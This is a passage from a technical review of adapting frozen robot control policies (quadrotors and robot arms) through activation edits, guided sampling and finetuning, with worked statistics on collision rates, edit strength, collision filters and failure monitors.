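Here v is the policy's own proposed change, g is the direction that raises the score fastest, and λ sets the strength. The method improved success rates by up to 31 percentage points over earlier steering methods on the CALVIN benchmark, and by up to 13% over frozen VLAs on LIBERO-PRO.

This approach would suit camera avoidance on a robot whose policy plans a path, since a program can easily score how much of the path is in a camera's view. The quadrotor policy outputs only the next four thrusts, and has no noise or planned path for this approach to use. Guided sampling also relies on movements that the policy can already produce, and a badly written score will push the robot towards the wrong place.

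### Choosing a method

Before training a network to adapt a frozen policy, it is worth checking whether one fixed setting would be enough. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Li, 2026) proposes a test for walking robots that compares a learned command chooser with one that issues the same commands just as often but at random times. If the learned chooser does no better, adapting the commands to the situation has not helped.

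For a simulated four-legged robot, perfect choices would have reduced mechanical work by 5.2%, but the learned chooser reduced it by only 0.55% more than the random one. Of four fuller tests on this robot and a humanoid, two came out against building the adapter and two were inconclusive. Learned edits look more promising for the quadrotor tasks, because the fixed edit helped little there.

When the answers to these questions conflict, a missing skill should usually take priority, because none of the lighter methods reliably adds one. Access to the policy comes next, because it determines which of the remaining methods are possible.

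| Question | Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill gap | The policy has never made the movement | New demonstrations and finetuning with replay, preferably with low-rank updates | Old skills fail under changed conditions |
| Skill gap | The policy has the movement but lacks the aim | An activation edit, with a steering policy if the right edit depends on the situation | The edit causes new failures while it is on |
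| Number of behaviours | Several aims take turns | One frozen policy with a separate edit or low-rank update for each aim | Two edits interfere if both are on |
| Number of behaviours | One correction should help with many tasks | A shared action correction trained on a wide range of tasks | Narrow training harms other tasks |
| Access | Engineers can change only the actions | A small action correction | Jerky movement or loss of balance |
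| Access | The policy generates actions from noise, and engineers can alter each sampling step | Guided sampling | The score misrepresents the aim |
| Compute | There is no simulator and no time for trial and error | A computed edit or guided sampling | A fixed edit fails when the situation changes |
| Compute | A simulator and a reliable reward are available | A steering policy, tested against a fixed edit and low-rank finetuning | The simulator differs from the real robot |
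| Lifetime | The behaviour is temporary or optional | An edit at run time | The software that applies it fails or slows the robot |
| Lifetime | The behaviour is permanent | Finetuning, or a fixed edit written into the weights | Later training brings the old behaviour back |

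## Checking the edited policy before and during use

An edited policy can go wrong because the editing software is faulty, the edits damage old skills, the edits are too strong, or new rooms and real robots differ from the simulator. Testing for these faults in that order helps locate the cause, since a problem that first appears at one stage most likely comes from whatever that stage added.

### Running the software without an edit

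The first test sets every gain to 1 and every offset to 0. The program still intercepts the activation, passes it through the SAE and inserts the result, so any change in the flight must come from the SAE or the software around it.

When Das and colleagues did this in the formation task, the formation error was 0.284, compared with 0.280 for the base policy. Collision-free episodes fell from 99.5% to 99.1%, and the share of robots reaching their goals fell from 99.7% to 99.0%. If these figures come from 1,000 episodes, like the main results, four more episodes had collisions, which could easily be chance.

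This test has to run in closed loop. OpenVLA failed even with an SAE that reproduced nearly all of the variance in its activations, which Jin and colleagues trace to its discrete action values. A small error can change part of an action to a different value, and the errors build up from step to step. Failed runs typically ended with the arm almost motionless, which left the camera image unchanged, so the policy kept producing the same near-zero action.

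The test is stricter if the program leaves the original activation in place and adds only the difference the edit makes. With no edit, the difference is zero, so the flight should exactly match the original in a simulator without randomness. Any discrepancy points to a software fault, such as reading the wrong layer.

### Comparing flights from the same starts

The next test switches the edits on and flies both policies from the same positions in the same rooms. Das and colleagues did this for cameras in 1,000 configurations. The collision-free share fell from 99.1% to 96.5%, so 35 episodes had a collision instead of 9. (Another version of the paper gives 95.5%, or 45 episodes.)

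The difference is 0.035 − 0.009 = 0.026. If we treat the two sets of flights as independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.009 × 0.991/1000 + 0.035 × 0.965/1000) ≈ 0.0065.

The 95% interval is 0.026 ± 1.96 × 0.0065, or about 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points. The samples aren't independent, because both policies flew in the same configurations. If the edited policy also crashed in all nine configurations where the base policy did, the interval narrows to 1.6 to 3.6 points. The increase is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

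Das and colleagues describe the edited policy as "largely retaining" its navigation behaviour, which is fair, since more than 96% of episodes were still free of collisions. But nearly four times as many episodes had a collision as before the edit. This ratio has a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 8 and is less certain than the difference, because only nine episodes had a collision before the edit. The collision-free percentage may be more useful to someone planning a single flight, but the increase in collisions is more useful to someone running a fleet all day. With 15-second episodes, a group of eight robots would have an episode with a collision about every 7 minutes of flying instead of every 28.

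Detours around cameras may not be the main cause of the extra collisions. Most of these collisions also appeared with gains alone, when 30 episodes had a collision but exposure to the cameras fell by only 4%. The robots may still have changed their paths without benefit, so this evidence is only suggestive. The intervals cover variation between rooms but not between training runs, and a steering policy retrained from a different random start might crash more or less often.

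It is best to decide how much harm is acceptable before looking at the results. Li gives each add-on to a walking robot a verdict of go, no-go or abstain. One add-on reduced mechanical work by 1.34% on average, but its rate of breaking the success or time limits could have been as high as 6.25%, above the 5% allowed. The benefit of matching commands to situations was also uncertain, so the verdict was abstain.

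For the cameras, suppose an operator accepts at most 3 extra percentage points of episodes with a collision. The interval of 1.3 to 3.9 contains this limit, so the verdict is to abstain and fly more tests. With a limit of 1 point the verdict would be no-go, and with 5 points it would be go. Li also resamples whole groups of related situations, because moments from the same run resemble one another. By the same reasoning, a flight of 1,500 steps counts as a single observation of whether robots collide.

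### Raising the strength

An edit that works at one strength may be close to one that fails. The fixed edits that Babu and colleagues tested on a VLA show how sudden the change can be. Here are the average success rates over their four sets of simulated tasks:

| Constant strength | Edit to raise the arm | Edit to speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 5 | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% |
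| 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% |

The height edit would have seemed harmless in a test that stopped at 10. When Jin and colleagues gradually suppressed features in π0.5, success also collapsed over a narrow range of strengths. They restricted the range on their real robot because a badly chosen edit could cause large movements and endanger people nearby.

For the quadrotor, one way to vary the strength is to replace each gain m and offset c with

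m_s = 1 + s(m − 1), c_s = s·c.

Setting s = 0 turns the edit off, and s = 1 applies it at its trained strength. Testing values slightly above 1 shows how much margin remains. Intermediate values also need testing, because the steering policy learned at full strength and a weaker detour may be too slow to clear an obstacle.

Feedback can reduce the need to set an edit's strength perfectly. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) studies robot policies that also predict how a scene will change. Fixed edits often made these policies worse by steering too hard, while edits whose strength depended on the current activation avoided this. However, the fixed edit did better against one kind of camera noise.

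Engineers still mostly choose strengths by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes for language models, so a strength that works well on one set of tests may do worse on another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this on four language models and seven behaviours. Raj chose the most effective edit that lowered scores on three benchmarks by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested it unchanged on new questions. The edit kept its effect and stayed within the permitted loss in 37.5%, 72.7% and 76.8% of cases, respectively.

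At the tightest limit, 23 of 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Raj used cautious statistical bounds, so some of the edits counted as exceeding the limit may have done so because of noise. Performance also fell outside the three benchmarks. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the fall was clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

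A quadrotor team could follow the same procedure by choosing the strength in one set of rooms and testing it in another. The tests in the second set should also cover skills the steering reward doesn't measure, such as coping with a goal that moves mid-flight.

### New layouts and real robots

Das and colleagues generated each configuration from a different random seed, but every room had three cameras with the same range. Tests with more cameras, other ranges and denser obstacles would show whether the steering policy had learned to avoid watched areas in general or only in rooms like these. Moving a camera by 30 cm without updating the robot's map would also be a useful test, since the steering policy depends entirely on that map.

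Hardware tests can reveal delays, sensor drift and lost radio messages. The Crazyflies have to compute the policy and its edits 100 times a second on a processor that also runs a stabilisation loop 1,000 times a second. Computing the edits on board without applying them is a sensible first step, because it tests the timing at little risk. But real flights are too few to measure rare collisions. After 20 flights without a collision, the true rate could still be about 14%, about four times the 3.5% measured in simulation.

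### What frozen weights save

Das and colleagues argue that finetuning "necessitates revalidation of the policy". Freezing the weights keeps earlier test results valid, but only while the edits and the SAE are off. When the edits are on, the thrusts also depend on the steering policy, its extra inputs and its recent edits. The edited policy is therefore a new controller, and Das and colleagues state that they provide no formal guarantee of its safety or stability.

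A simple example shows how an edit can make a stable policy unstable. Suppose that a policy corrects 30% of a robot's sideways error at each step, and that an edit multiplies this correction by a gain m. The next error is

e_next = (1 − 0.3m)·e.

With m = 1, each step multiplies the error by 0.7, so it shrinks towards zero. With m = 5, the factor is −0.5, so the robot overshoots but still settles. With m = 7, the factor is −1.1, so a 10 cm error becomes 11 cm on the other side and grows to 26 cm after ten steps. The quadrotor experiments allow feature gains of up to 10. These gains affect the thrusts in a more complicated way, but they could cause the same kind of overcorrection.

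An edited policy needs the same behavioural tests as a finetuned one. Freezing the base policy saves work when one robot has several optional behaviours, because they all share a tested fallback. But engineers also need to test the switch back to the base policy, because it may happen in situations that the base policy's tests rarely included, such as four quadrotors flying half a metre apart. They can switch the edits off at random moments in simulation and count the collisions that follow.

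### Activations outside the training range

An edit can produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. This seems to be why overly large edits reduced success on robot arms.

Language models provide more detailed evidence of what strong edits cost. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compare two valid answers to the same question, one with the desired trait and one with its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

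preference = ln(P₊/P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋)].

Suppose a strong edit changes the probability of the desired answer from 0.3 to 0.09 and that of the other valid answer from 0.1 to 0.01. Preference doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, but utility falls from −0.4 to −2.2. The desired answer is now nine times as likely as the other, but the chance that the model gives either valid answer has fallen from 40% to 10%.

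In two language models, preference rose with strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to activations leaving the region that training covered. A formula based on this idea fits the curves well, though that doesn't prove the explanation. LoRA and other weight changes produced similar curves, so finetuning doesn't avoid the problem.

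*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can produce the activations of a steered language model. This doesn't show that steering does harm, because an activation can differ from every natural one by a harmless amount. The proof also relies on prompts forming a countable set, whereas a quadrotor's forty inputs vary continuously. An edited quadrotor activation might therefore exactly match one that the network would produce in another situation, such as when there is a pillar on the quadrotor's left.

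For a robot, it is more useful to measure how unusual each edited activation x' is. If μ is the average of the unedited activations and Σ their covariance matrix, one measure is

D² = (x' − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x' − μ).

Suppose two uncorrelated numbers in the activation have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. Adding 0.4 to each moves the first by 0.8 standard deviations, which is ordinary, and the second by 4, which is rare. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* reports a related comparison for VLAs, in which the activations in successful steered attempts stayed close to the average of the unedited policy's successes throughout the task.

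An edit with a small D can still be unsafe. For example, an activation that normally occurs when there is no obstacle ahead is ordinary, but it is dangerous when there is one. Standard performance scores can also miss damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), strongly steered language models lost coherence in ways that tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict. For a quadrotor, it would make sense to record vibration and motor load as well as collisions.

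### Limits on the edits and on the commands

Bounds on gains and offsets prevent a software error or an extreme output from producing a very large edit, but a sequence of permitted edits, such as those from the squashed Gaussian in the formation task, can still be harmful.

An independent collision filter acts later, on the command itself. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that must stay at or above zero. Let h be the distance to an obstacle minus a safety margin. A command changes the robot's acceleration, so it affects h only through the second derivative ḧ. One possible rule is

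ḧ + 4ḣ + 4h ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. If h is 1 m and the robot is approaching at 1.5 m/s, then ḣ = −1.5 and ḧ must be at least 2, so the robot has to brake at 2 m/s² or more. If the policy's command already does this, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter chooses the closest command that does.

The filter has to act early enough for the robot to brake in time. At 0.5 m and 3 m/s, the rule requires braking at 10 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 6 m/s² needs 0.75 m to stop, so it will break the safety margin whatever the filter does. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) includes acceleration limits in the filter's design.

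This kind of filter suits an edited policy because it does not depend on the policy behaving well. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports tests with a policy designed to crash a real quadrotor. The filter used an onboard laser scanner and kept the quadrotor safe indoors and outdoors. *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a similar filter into a standard autopilot, where it adjusts the requested acceleration.

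The edited quadrotor policy outputs rotor thrusts instead of a requested acceleration, so it would need a different filter. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a closer match, because its filter corrects thrust and torque. In its test, a quadrotor flew past nine obstacles three times without a collision, but three flights are too few to rule out a true collision rate as high as 63%. The robot also carried a much more powerful computer than a Crazyflie carries and got its position from an external motion-capture system.

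A collision filter can't prevent a collision with an obstacle missing from its map or sensor readings. It also doesn't check whether the robot reaches its goal or stays out of view, and its corrections may move the robot in front of a camera. Like action clipping on a robot arm, it enforces only the limits an engineer has specified.

### Monitors and switching back

A monitor on internal features can detect failures that have no simple geometric description. Ahmed and colleagues' monitor records which named SAE features are active, how long they have been active recently and how often they switch on and off. A simple classifier turns this record into a score, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score stays high for several steps. In simulation, it caught 99% of π0.5's failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts.

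The monitor was less reliable on a real arm. In a task with a pot and a stove, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. When the arm had to stack two cups inside a third, the monitor caught every failure on the second cup. It caught none on the first, because those failed attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned to recognise.

False alarms matter because most flights succeed. Suppose 35 of 1,000 flights would end in a collision. A monitor with the simulated arm's error rates would catch all or nearly all of these and raise about 29 false alarms. With the real arm's rates on the stove task, it would catch about 25 and raise about 125 false alarms, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

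The monitor was also trained on data from an unedited policy. An edit changes some of the features the monitor reads, which could trigger alarms during normal steering or hide a real failure. Engineers could give the monitor the activation from before the edit, but they would still need to retrain it on edited flights because the edits lead the robot into different situations.

An alarm can switch the edits off, which stops any harm they are still causing. However, if the robot has already reached a dangerous speed or position, the base policy may not be able to recover. Switching the edits off also removes the new behaviour, so a quadrotor edited to avoid a camera's view may fly straight through it if the alarm goes off nearby.

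Li requires an add-on to return control to the base policy whenever its correction is uncertain. In Makowski and colleagues' navigation robot, the edit instead stayed off until the base policy had failed and an operator switched it on. This limits how long the edit can do harm, but it suits only failures that leave time to recover. Makowski and colleagues say that triggering the edit automatically needs more research.
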